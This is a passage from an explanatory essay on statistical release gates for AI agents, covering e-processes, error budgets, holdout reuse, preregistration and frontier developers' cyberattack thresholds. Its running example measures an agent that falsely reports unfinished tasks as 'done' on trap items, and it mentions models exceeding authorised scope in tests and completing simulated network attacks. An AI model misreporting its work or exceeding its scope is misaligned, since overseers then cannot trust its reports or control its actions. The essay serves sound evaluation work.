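Pollanen's example has 20 gates, a δ of 5%, a precision target of 99%, and 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one. If the developer has already shown that a gate passes at least 30% of acceptable models, then *U*, the upper bound on the share of unacceptable models that pass, must be at most 0.30 × 0.01 ÷ (0.99 × 100), or about 0.003%. Each gate has two bounds, so each bound may fail with probability 0.05 ÷ 40, or 0.125%. Even if no unacceptable model passes, the developer needs about ln(800) ÷ 0.0000303, or 221,000, labelled unacceptable models to bring *U* that low. If the gate passes only 9.7% of acceptable models, the number rises to about 682,000.

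So many models are needed mainly because the target is strict and good models are rare. Even a shortlist of one gate would need about 122,000 models. With equal numbers of good and unacceptable models and a target of 90%, 20 gates would require only 198 unacceptable models. The labelled models must also be representative of future candidates and independent, which checkpoints from one training run usually aren't. For most developers, it is far cheaper to certify one agent on many traps than to certify the gate on many agents.

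### Looking more than once

All these bounds assume that the developer fixed the number of items in advance. Adding items until the agent passes gives a bad agent repeated chances to pass by luck. Cho and Sun (2026) prove a lower bound on this effect in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*. If each check of the results has at least a 5% chance of giving a misleading pass, regardless of earlier results, the chance of at least one misleading pass in ten checks is at least 39%.

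Always-valid tests stay correct however often the developer looks. They use an e-process, a running total that starts at 1 and does not grow on average if the hypothesis under test is true. For the hypothesis that the agent's trap rate is at least 5%, the developer could use these two steps:

- After each trap that the agent avoids, multiply the total by 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or 1.032.
- After each failure, multiply it by 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 0.4.

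If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.032 + 0.05 × 0.4, which is 1. At higher rates it is lower. Ville's inequality therefore implies that if the true rate is 5% or higher, the probability that the total ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. This lets the developer check after every trap and clear the agent as soon as the total reaches 20.

This freedom requires more data. An agent that never fails needs 97 traps, compared with 59 in a fixed-length test, and each failure adds about 30 more. The multipliers suit an agent with a true failure rate of 2%, which needs about 250 traps on average. An agent with a rate of 3% would need more than 1,100, so a developer that expects such agents should choose different multipliers before testing starts.

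Cho and Sun used an e-process to decide when to release single outputs, not whole models. A small language model wrote ten successive programs for each task, and after each one the system saw what share of 30 visible tests it passed. The system compared that score with a pool of 170 high scores from earlier, incorrect programs. The comparison gave a P-value, which updated the e-process. Another 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was really correct. On 30 tasks the model never wrote a correct program, so every release there was an error:

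| Release rule | False releases on 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on 148 solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Stable, high test score | 23.3% | 93.2% |
| One P-value of at most 20% | 6.7% | 99.3% |
| One P-value of at most 10% or 5% | 0% | 0% |
| E-process, 20% error | 3.3% | 80.4% |
| E-process, 10% error | 0% | 77.0% |
| E-process, 5% error | 0% | 74.3% |

No single P-value could meet the 10% threshold, because 24 of the 170 incorrect programs had passed every visible test, giving even a perfect score a P-value of 14.6%. The e-process could still release a program by combining several such scores, but it took 6.3 steps on average at the 10% level, compared with 2.5 for the stable-score rule. There were no false releases on the 30 unsolved tasks, which puts the upper bound on the false-release rate at 9.5%. This supports the 10% guarantee, but 30 tasks are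 too few to confirm the 5% one.

The method also assumes that wrong programs in use score no better than those in the pool, given everything seen so far. One task shows how this can fail. The model's incorrect programs passed 29 of the 30 visible tests at every step, and each time the total grew by a factor of 1.185. After ten steps the total was 5.5, below the 10 needed at the 10% level, but four more repetitions would have reached it. Because repeating a result adds no new evidence, the developer also cannot rerun the same 200 traps and keep multiplying.

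### A stream of candidates

A team that keeps producing new versions will eventually clear a bad one by luck, even if it tests each version properly at 5%. An error budget limits this risk over the whole sequence. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, developed one for systems that propose changes to themselves. With a total budget δ, the test of the *k*-th candidate may err with probability

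δ ÷ [*k*(*k* + 1)]

These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the sequence is. If δ is 5%, the first candidate gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, even if each proposal depends on the results of earlier ones.

Without such a limit, errors accumulate quickly. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a system adopted any change that did better in a quick comparison on eight tasks. Over 40 rounds, it adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs.

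The guarantee holds only if the developer freezes each candidate before drawing that candidate's test data, and counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. Lonkar, who uses a similar budget, adds that the count must not restart after a rejection or when the team changes its approach. The candidates must also be unable to alter the test, the scoring or the count.

For the reporting agent, the stricter levels add little work. With no failures and a 5% limit, the first candidate needs 72 traps, the tenth 151 and the hundredth 239. The larger burden is that every candidate needs fresh traps, about 20,000 in total for the first hundred. Wu and colleagues allow a less demanding version that draws new random samples from one fixed pool, but the result then applies only to the items in that pool.

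An error budget limits errors due to chance but does not protect against a biased grader. Lonkar simulated campaigns of ten candidates in which the grader overrated every candidate by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gate with an error budget but no check of the grader accepted a harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, even with 80,000 items per test. A gate that also estimated the grader's bias from separate samples accepted no harmful candidates, but with 5,000 items in each sample it accepted only 66% of the good ones. The simulation involved no real agents.

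The error budget also does not account for changes in use. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines an error budget with always-valid tests and tries to correct for how an adopted change alters the tasks on which the system is judged. The paper reports that the individual statistical tools are established, but says it has no proof that the combination is safe when the system under test also proposes the changes.

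### Limited feedback from a reused set

A team that cannot create a fresh holdout set for every version can reuse one and restrict what it learns from each test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* shows in a simulation that an analyst can overfit a holdout set, and it proposes a method called the reusable holdout. When the team requests a result, software compares the development set result with the holdout result. If the two roughly agree, the team sees only the development result, so it learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ too much, the team sees the holdout result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed allowance for such disclosures. The method can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

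The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, does something similar for competitions. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a minimum step, and otherwise repeats the old score. Suppose the reporting agent's best trap rate so far is 6%, and the step is 1.5 points. If a new version scores 5%, the Ladder still reports 6%, but if it scores 4%, the Ladder reports 4%. This hides small lucky gains, so the team can't build on them. The Ladder keeps the best published score close to its true value, but it doesn't give an accurate score for every version.

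Both methods work best with large sets. On 200 traps, the standard error near the pass mark is about 1.5 points, so noise or steps large enough to protect the set would also hide most real improvements. The team also can't read the traps its agent failed, and reading them is often how it learns what to fix. A small suite is usually more useful as an open development set, with a separate confirmation set for the decision.

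### Choosing the significance level afterwards

The significance level is one choice that a researcher can, in a limited sense, safely make after seeing the data, if the test uses e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The total in an e-process at any moment is an e-value. The statisticians Peter Grünwald and Nick Koning have each studied this use of e-values.

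Let *E* be the e-value and α the significance level, which may depend on the data. The test rejects the hypothesis if *E* is at least 1 ÷ α. Suppose each rejection carries a penalty of 1 ÷ α, and there is no penalty otherwise. The penalty never exceeds *E*, so its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. If α is fixed at 5%, the test therefore rejects at most 5% of true hypotheses, which is the usual guarantee. If α is chosen after seeing the data, a smaller α brings a larger penalty, but the average is still at most 1. Ordinary P-values don't limit the average penalty in this way, and it becomes infinite if a researcher always sets α to the observed P-value.

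Suppose the agent fails four of 200 traps. With the multipliers above, the e-value is 11.3, below the 20 needed at the 5% level. The developer may still report the evidence at a level of 1 ÷ 11.3, or 8.8%. The usual binomial test gives a P-value of 2.6% for the same result, so the flexibility considerably weakens the claim the developer can make. The guarantee is also an average over everything the developer might report, so claims made at the 8.8% level may be wrong more than 8.8% of the time.

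None of this justifies moving the pass mark. The e-value measures the evidence that the trap rate is below 5%, and the developer may decide after the results how much evidence to claim. But whether a trap rate of 7% would be tolerable depends on the harm that errors cause. The developer also may not choose the multipliers, the traps or the best of several agents after seeing the results, because the chosen e-value would then average more than 1.

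### When a missed danger is the costly error

Strict corrections make the reporting agent's gate harder to pass, so they make it more cautious. In tests for dangerous capabilities, they often have the opposite effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments that compare what people can do with and without a model's help, using harmless stand-ins for tasks such as making a weapon. The null hypothesis is usually that the model gives no extra help, and a significant result is treated as a warning. A stricter correction therefore makes warnings less likely.

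Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in AI model evaluations, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and that corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni, can hide real risks. They recommend using lenient corrections and reporting both corrected and uncorrected P-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. They also recommend that studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase in what people can achieve.

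Suppose evaluators test a model on 20 tasks, the model is dangerous on one, and the test of that task has an 80% chance of detecting the danger at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers that chance to 37%. Without any correction, however, 20 independent tests raise at least one alarm for 64% of harmless models, and evaluators who see alarms that often may stop taking them seriously. Reporting both the corrected and uncorrected P-values doesn't solve the problem, because someone who has seen the results can then act on whichever is more convenient.

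Two measures avoid most of this conflict. Evaluators can treat an uncorrected alarm as a reason to repeat the test on fresh data instead of as a verdict. They can also require evidence of safety instead of treating a non-significant result as proof of it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend doing this with equivalence tests, which require evidence that the effect lies within limits set in advance. If the model has to pass such a test on all 20 tasks, no correction is needed, since a model that is dangerous on even one task has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. However, this requirement also makes harmless models more likely to fail. One with a 95% chance of passing each independent test passes all 20 only 36% of the time, so evaluators need enough participants to give harmless models a much higher chance of passing each test.

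### The verdict on the reporting agent

The agent with nine failures in 200 traps is still on hold. The team has seen its results, so the suite of 400 items is now a development set. The developer writes 650 new traps, each from its own template, and collects 650 new honest positives. From the development results, it picks three cutoffs for the completeness score and fixes the following rule:

- It tests the cutoffs in the order 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and stops at the first that fails the trap condition.
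- A cutoff meets that condition with at most 23 failures in 650 traps. An agent with a true trap rate of 5% would do this well less than 5% of the time.
- The agent must also recognise at least 585 of the 650 honest positives, an observed rate of 90%.
- If several cutoffs qualify, the developer uses the lowest.

The honest-positive condition has no confidence margin because errors on honest positives cost the developer little. Under the earlier cost assumptions, a two-point drop on the honest positives costs $180 a day, while a two-point rise on the traps costs $3,196.

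| Cutoff | Failures in 200 development traps | Honest positives recognised, of 200 | Failures in 650 new traps | New honest positives recognised, of 650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 175 | 8 | 568 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 181 | 17 | 588 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 184 | 31 | 595 |

The original cutoff of 0.80 fails the trap condition because the true rate could be as high as 6.4%, even though the observed rate of 4.8% is below the 5% mark. Both stricter cutoffs meet the condition, but only the 0.85 cutoff also identifies enough honest positives. The agent therefore passes with a cutoff of 0.85 instead of 0.80.

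A Bonferroni correction for three cutoffs would have allowed up to 20 failures at each cutoff and led to the same verdict. With that correction, the upper bound on the trap failure rate at the 0.85 cutoff is 4.3%. For the 200 trap-like tasks a day, that is an average of at most 8.6 false "done" reports, which is within the limit of ten. The best estimate is about five. If the agent had failed 24 traps at 0.85, only the 0.90 cutoff would have met the trap condition. The agent recognises too few finished tasks at 0.90, so it would have failed the gate.

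## Committing to a threshold, changing it and reporting it

The verdict on the reporting agent is credible because the developer set its rule before running the new items. Such a plan is called a preregistration if a dated copy is filed where the developer can no longer change it. Preregistration is rare in AI. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) notes that AI research venues do not require it, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes it as almost absent from safety evaluation.

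### What a commitment has to fix

A plan fixes only the choices it covers, and small choices left out of it can decide a result. Gringras tested whether six language models score worse on safety benchmarks when they run inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up a model's task, gives the model tools or has it review its own drafts. The scoring software could not read some of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers. A scaffold called ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool use, lowered that model's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they were excluded. The choice of grader mattered even more, because identifying refusals by keywords instead of using a language model as judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

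A commitment for an evaluation gate should therefore settle at least:

- the metric, and whether the mark applies to all items together or to each kind separately
- the items and the conditions of the run, including the prompt, the tools and the computing budget
- which items and responses to exclude, and how to count missing or unreadable ones
- the grader and its version
- the threshold, with any confidence requirement
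- the number of attempts
- what happens after a pass, a fail or an unclear result
- who may change any of this, and until when

Plans often don't say whether the pass mark applies to the average score or to each type of question. In Gringras's study, a mark on the average safety score would have hidden a large drop on one type. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first changed the average by only 0.8 points, but it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contains the answer, because the models more often replied that they could not tell.

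The computing budget can also change whether a model passes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites tests in which models attack a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that is allowed to set the budget after a trial run can therefore partly control the result.

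As in any search, more attempts make a lucky pass more likely. An agent with a true trap rate of 5% has just under a 5% chance of meeting the limit of 23 failures in 650 traps. If the developer may try three fresh suites and report the best result, that chance rises to about 14%.

The developer also needs to prove when the plan was written. Many researchers store a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A hash shows that the file is unchanged, but not when somebody wrote it, so the developer should lodge the hash with someone outside the team. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, O'Hare (2026) treats everything from one run as exploratory because O'Hare had hashed an early plan but not entered it in the project's version history before the run, and a pilot had already used some of the data.

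### A specimen for the reporting agent

For the running example, the whole commitment fits in one paragraph:

> The team will run version 2 of the agent once on each of 650 new traps and 650 new honest positives, with its current prompt, tools and time limit. Software will read the status field and count a missing or unreadable report as "not done". If the test server fails, the team will repeat every affected run. Two reviewers who have not seen the agent's reports will check all 1,300 items beforehand, and nobody may remove an item afterwards without a blind recheck of the whole set. The team will test cutoffs of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in that order and stop at the first with more than 23 failures on the traps. It will release the agent at the lowest cutoff that meets this limit and recognises at least 585 honest positives. If no cutoff qualifies, the agent stays out of use, and any changed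 version must be tested on new items. The 5% limit behind these numbers assumes ten repairable errors and 200 trap-like tasks a day. The head of evaluation, who does not report to the agent's developers, may change this plan until the run starts. Later changes apply only to the next candidate. The team will publish all counts, whatever the result.

The sentence about server failures prevents a team from choosing which crashed runs to repeat. A crashed run is scored as "not done", which is the right answer on a trap and the wrong one on an honest positive. A team that repeated only the crashed runs on honest positives would improve its rate there and leave its rate on traps inflated by crashes.

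The sentence about the ten errors and 200 tasks lets anyone who later doubts the 5% see which figure to recount, but it doesn't affect the verdict.

### What commitments have cost

A commitment is hardest to keep when a result narrowly misses the threshold. In *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*, Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026) asked whether a learned rule should replace a laboratory's fixed plan for deciding which chemical compounds to image again. The rule had to meet seven criteria, one of which was that the upper confidence bound on the share of false discoveries could be at most 35%. A false discovery was a selected compound for which the extra images brought no worthwhile gain.

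No rule met all seven criteria on the development data. The researchers froze the one that came closest, whose upper bound on the false discovery rate was 35.11% against a limit of 35%, and applied it to 11,265 new compounds. It selected 595 and met six criteria. Of the 595, 206 (34.6%) counted as false discoveries, but the upper bound was 37.97%, so the researchers kept the fixed plan. A team that hadn't committed to the criterion in advance could easily have argued that the rule passed because 34.6% is below 35%. To meet the criterion as written, the rule could have made only about 188 false discoveries in a selection of this size.

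Bi and colleagues then tried other cutoffs on the same data. The best selections contained useful compounds at 1.24 times the rate of the whole library, compared with 1.15 times for the frozen rule. The researchers label these analyses post hoc and treat them as a reason to develop a new rule, not as evidence that one works. The frozen rule's miss was unsurprising, since it had already missed the same criterion in development. A developer with only one confirmation set should hesitate to use it on a rule with that record.

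The same study shows that prespecified thresholds can differ in strictness. On a second collection of data, the limit on the false-discovery rate was 45%, and it applied to the estimate instead of the upper bound. The researchers had revised these criteria during development but fixed them before the final test. The rule there passed with a false-discovery rate of 39.9%, although it would have failed the first collection's criterion by a wide margin. Bi and colleagues warn against comparing the two verdicts on one scale.

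A commitment is much easier to make when it has no consequence. O'Hare studied organisations that share a published decision rule, each with private records suggesting that the rule is wrong for some of its own cases. A learning program searches each organisation's records for a correction, and an evidence gate lets it propose one only if the correction fits the records better than chance would explain. O'Hare set a limit in advance that the gate should let through a proposal at most 10% of the time when the outcomes in the records are shuffled. In two runs with different gate settings, the gate let one through 46.3% and 76.0% of the time.

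O'Hare reports the failure in the abstract and in a section on where the method fails, but argues that the gate only partly caused it. Shuffling scatters failures among parts that the published rule accepts, so a stricter rule does fit the shuffled records better. O'Hare therefore tuned the gate on another test, in which the published rule is correct and 10% of the labels are wrong. With the chosen setting, the gate made false proposals 3.9% of the time on development data, within a limit of 5%. On fresh data the rate was 4.3% overall, but 6.2% for organisations with 100 records.

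The argument about shuffling is plausible, and readers can judge it because O'Hare reports the results of both tests. But the 10% limit was not one of the study's endpoints, so missing it didn't change any verdict. That is acceptable in research, but a limit in a release gate is only a threshold if someone has to act on it.

The plan for Gringras's study defined a scaffold as equivalent to no scaffold if the 90% confidence interval for the change in the safety score lay within two points of zero. The interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the scaffold with a critic, so both counted as equivalent. Neither would have with a margin of one point, so someone free to choose the margin after seeing the results could have reported either conclusion. A third scaffold, which splits each question among several calls to the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points and would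 not have counted as equivalent under any reasonable margin.

The plan also listed 29 analytic choices and called for checking whether the results held across roughly 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of them. The finished study varied three choices in its main check, giving 18 combinations, and nine in a wider one, giving 384. A nine-entry table compares the plan with what Gringras did. In four entries, the final version follows the plan after all. The others include a different statistical model, an added sixth language model and an output limit that a configuration error had set too low. Only one of four predictions about particular benchmarks held up.

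The plan for a second registered experiment required new items, but all 600 had already appeared in the main study, and Gringras didn't run the registered tests. The paper therefore presents the results as descriptive only.

A system can also clearly pass a criterion that was fixed in advance. İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, tested a system that reads engineering requirements and decides which sensor to use and with which sign. A wrong sign can make a machine unstable. A small language model proposes an answer, and a separate gate releases it only if fixed rules can derive it from the text. İşcan set a limit of 5% on false releases before the benchmark existed and applied it once. None of the 83 releases was false, which put the upper bound on the false-release rate at 3.54%. One false release would have raised the bound to 5.6%, and the system would have failed.

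A later run outside the benchmark did produce a false release, one in 146. That is still compatible with a rate below 5%, since the upper bound is 3.2%. The sealed 5% criterion did not cover mistakes by users. The system may ask the user for a missing fact, and in the sealed test the simulated user was always right. When İşcan supplied wrong answers, the gate released them in 169 of 431 cases.

Committing to a threshold also takes time. In a survey cited by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, researchers reported that preregistration made their projects longer and more stressful, but on the whole they recommended it.

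### When a mark may change

Some plans are wrong, and following them would be worse than changing them. Gringras had registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but they turned out to be factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a certain mechanism. Gringras filed an addendum with 500 suitable questions and kept the original ones as a control, to see whether scaffolds interfere with factual recall. This is the best kind of reason for a change, because anyone who reads the original questions can see the fault without knowing how any model scored.

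A developer that changes a pass threshold, or the test items behind it, should give a reason that others can check without using the tested model's results, report the outcome under both the old and the new rule, and confirm the new rule on data that played no part in the change. When fixing broken items, the developer should apply the same check to every item, including those the model got right, and test the model again on new items if the fixes changed whether it passed.

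Correcting a wrong estimate of harm requires a different kind of fresh data. Suppose the run on 650 traps comes before the recount described earlier, which found 120 trap-like tasks a day instead of 200 and so raised the mark to 8.3%. At the original cutoff of 0.80, the true rate could be as high as 6.4%, so the cutoff fails the old mark but meets the new one. The developer would have to report both results.

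Testing more traps would add little, because the doubtful figure is now the estimate of 120 trap-like tasks a day. A second, independent sample of past tasks would test it. If 24 of 2,000 randomly chosen tasks were trap-like, the estimate would again be 120 a day, but the upper confidence bound would be about 170. At 170 a day, the mark would be only 5.9%, which the agent has not shown it meets. The team could draw a larger sample or keep the cutoff of 0.85, which passed without any change to the mark.

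A third reason to change a threshold is that the test has become saturated, meaning that nearly every system gets nearly every item right and the score no longer separates them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a description of practice among the forum's member companies, notes that developers typically respond with harder variants or new tasks. A harder suite needs its own threshold. If the current agent falls for one in 200 of the old traps and 14 in 200 of the new ones, it passes a 5% limit on the old suite and fails the same limit on the new one. The developer has to estimate how common the new kind of trap is in use and derive the limit again.

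In tests for dangerous capabilities, a high score is a warning, and replacing a saturated test can hide it. Suppose a company has decided that a model scoring above 80% on a set of biology questions needs stronger safeguards. A new model scores 92%. The company concludes that the questions were too easy and writes harder ones, on which the model scores 40%. The company has in effect raised the danger threshold after seeing the result. The questions may well have been too easy, but the company should keep the stronger safeguards until the new test has its own justified threshold.

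The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence of tests that is open to the same problem. A developer may first compare a new model with an older one already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test whether the model lacks some skill that an attacker would need, and then simulate a large part of an attack. Each step gives more direct evidence, so a later pass can properly outweigh an earlier warning, but each step also adds another chance to pass. A developer should decide before the first test which results lead to the next step and which end the sequence.

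### Do fixed marks lock in early mistakes?

Teams set thresholds when they know least about the test, so critics can fairly object that a binding threshold gives a team's earliest guess more authority than anything it learns later. Gringras's mislabelled questions illustrate this problem well, and O'Hare's 10% limit may be another example.

The objection isn't decisive, because a commitment allows changes as long as the team labels them and confirms them on fresh data. An early mistake therefore usually leads only to a delay. Under the earlier cost rule, a week's delay for a retest costs about $23,000 if the agent's true trap rate is 3%. Releasing an agent with a rate of 8% costs about $140,000 if a month passes before anyone notices. If the retest can show which of the two rates is the true one, waiting is cheaper unless the team is already about 86% sure that the rate is 3%. After 12 failures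 in 200 traps, the chance that the rate was 3% was 14%.

Delaying a release can do harm. If the version in use is leaking customers' data and the new one stops the leak, it would be foolish to hold the new one back because it narrowly missed the threshold on traps. A good plan therefore names a person who can make an exception, requires a written reason and sets an end date. Reports should then describe the release as a documented exception, not a pass.

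The objection is strongest when the early mistake was setting a lenient threshold. If a team discovers, after a pass, that its traps never covered deleted files, it should not release the agent just because it met the planned threshold. Passing should therefore permit a release without requiring it. A developer can stop a release for a new reason at any time, since stopping cannot approve a bad system. It should still log the reason, because a team that invents objections only to rival groups' candidates is also choosing its rule based on the results.

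### What frontier developers commit to

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that say which dangerous capabilities call for extra safeguards. Of 12 such policies that the evaluation organisation METR examined in 2025, nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. That paper also sets side by side three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks:

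| Framework | Threshold for cyberattacks | Includes a number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | No |
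| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | – |

Anthropic's previous version named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk and said the exact threshold was still unclear. The 2026 version dropped the category without settling the threshold, although the company still tests for the capability.

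OpenAI published the wording of its thresholds a year before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so it could not have fitted the wording to that model's results. But an outsider with a threshold's wording and a model's test scores still couldn't calculate whether the model had crossed it, because somebody has to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened" or "sufficient uplift". OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on the harm it would add, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

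The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments in which experts interpret scores in context. This lets them notice that a model refused to answer instead of lacking the knowledge, or that a benchmark no longer resembles the threat. A threshold fixed a year earlier can't take these problems into account. But knowing the result and the release date can also sway the experts' judgment without anyone noticing. The forum's report recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and making clear who is accountable for the decision. A company could go further by publishing, before each round of tests, which results would normally mean that the model has crossed the threshold, and explaining in writing any decision that departs from this, so that experts could still overrule the threshold but readers would know when they had.

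*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a numeric minimum for all companies. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, fixed software around the model and a preregistered number of trials. Companies would need stronger safeguards if the lower confidence bound on the share of completed attacks is above zero. Using the lower bound is meant to prevent a single lucky completion from deciding the result.

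With the exact binomial method that the paper specifies, a single success puts the lower bound above zero, however many trials there were. One completed attack in ten trials gives a lower bound of 0.25%. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one completion", and it becomes easier to trigger as trials are added. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would trigger it in 40% of tests with ten trials and in 79% of tests with 30. A danger warning that triggers too easily may be sensible, but this rule would give companies a reason to prefer tests with fewer trials.

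A rule that required more than one lucky run would need a limit above zero, such as a lower bound of at least 5%. The paper avoids such a number because somebody would have to defend it. Of the two models that had completed the attack, GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten trials, a lower bound of 2.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten, a lower bound of 26%, so only Mythos Preview would meet the 5% limit.

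These scores also show why the number of trials and the conditions must be fixed. The UK AI Security Institute first reported three completions in ten for Mythos Preview, and the six come from a later evaluation. Chance could explain the difference. Both scores are above zero, so the proposed rule gives the same result for each, but a 50% threshold would have given opposite results. The paper also lists several earlier models with no completions in ten trials as having a success rate below 5%. Ten failures aren't enough to show that, since the upper bound on the rate is 26%. Even the increase from none in ten to two in ten could be luck, because two equally capable models would split two successes that way about a quarter of the time.

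Internal tests can stop a release even if the company has published no numerical threshold. Suppose a company shelves a planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That would be good evidence that a model could fail the tests, which a threshold the company always moves can't provide. Outsiders still wouldn't know whether the company had set the standard beforehand or decided after reading the results, but this matters less for a decision to hold a model back than for a decision to release one.

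So far, the law mostly requires companies to keep the commitments they wrote themselves. California's SB-53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a standard shared with other developers. How much the law can enforce therefore depends on how precise the framework is and on the rules for revising it.

### What to disclose

AI release reports could adopt a reporting rule from medicine. Under the current version of STARD (2015), a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, authors should define each cutoff, give the reason for it, and say whether it was prespecified or exploratory. A release report could do this in a few lines, but it should also give the number of candidates and attempts, which matter more when a team can produce a new version every day.

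An evaluation report should also give counts as well as the verdict, list every departure from the plan, and show the result with and without any disputed exclusion. Gringras's and O'Hare's tables of departures are good models. They include changes that made no difference and embarrassing errors, so readers have less reason to suspect that the list is selective.

For the reporting agent, the disclosure could read:

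> The agent passed at a cutoff of 0.85, reporting "done" on 17 of 650 traps (2.6%) and 588 of 650 honest positives (90.5%). The team tested three cutoffs. At 0.90 the agent recognised too few honest positives (568), and at 0.80 it failed too many traps (31). The team fixed all limits before the run, did not change them and removed no items. This was the first use of these items. The team chose the three cutoffs using an earlier suite, on which the agent failed 5 of 200 traps at 0.85.

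A customer who can tolerate a trap rate of at most 2% can see from these counts that the agent has not met that limit, even though it passed the developer's gate.
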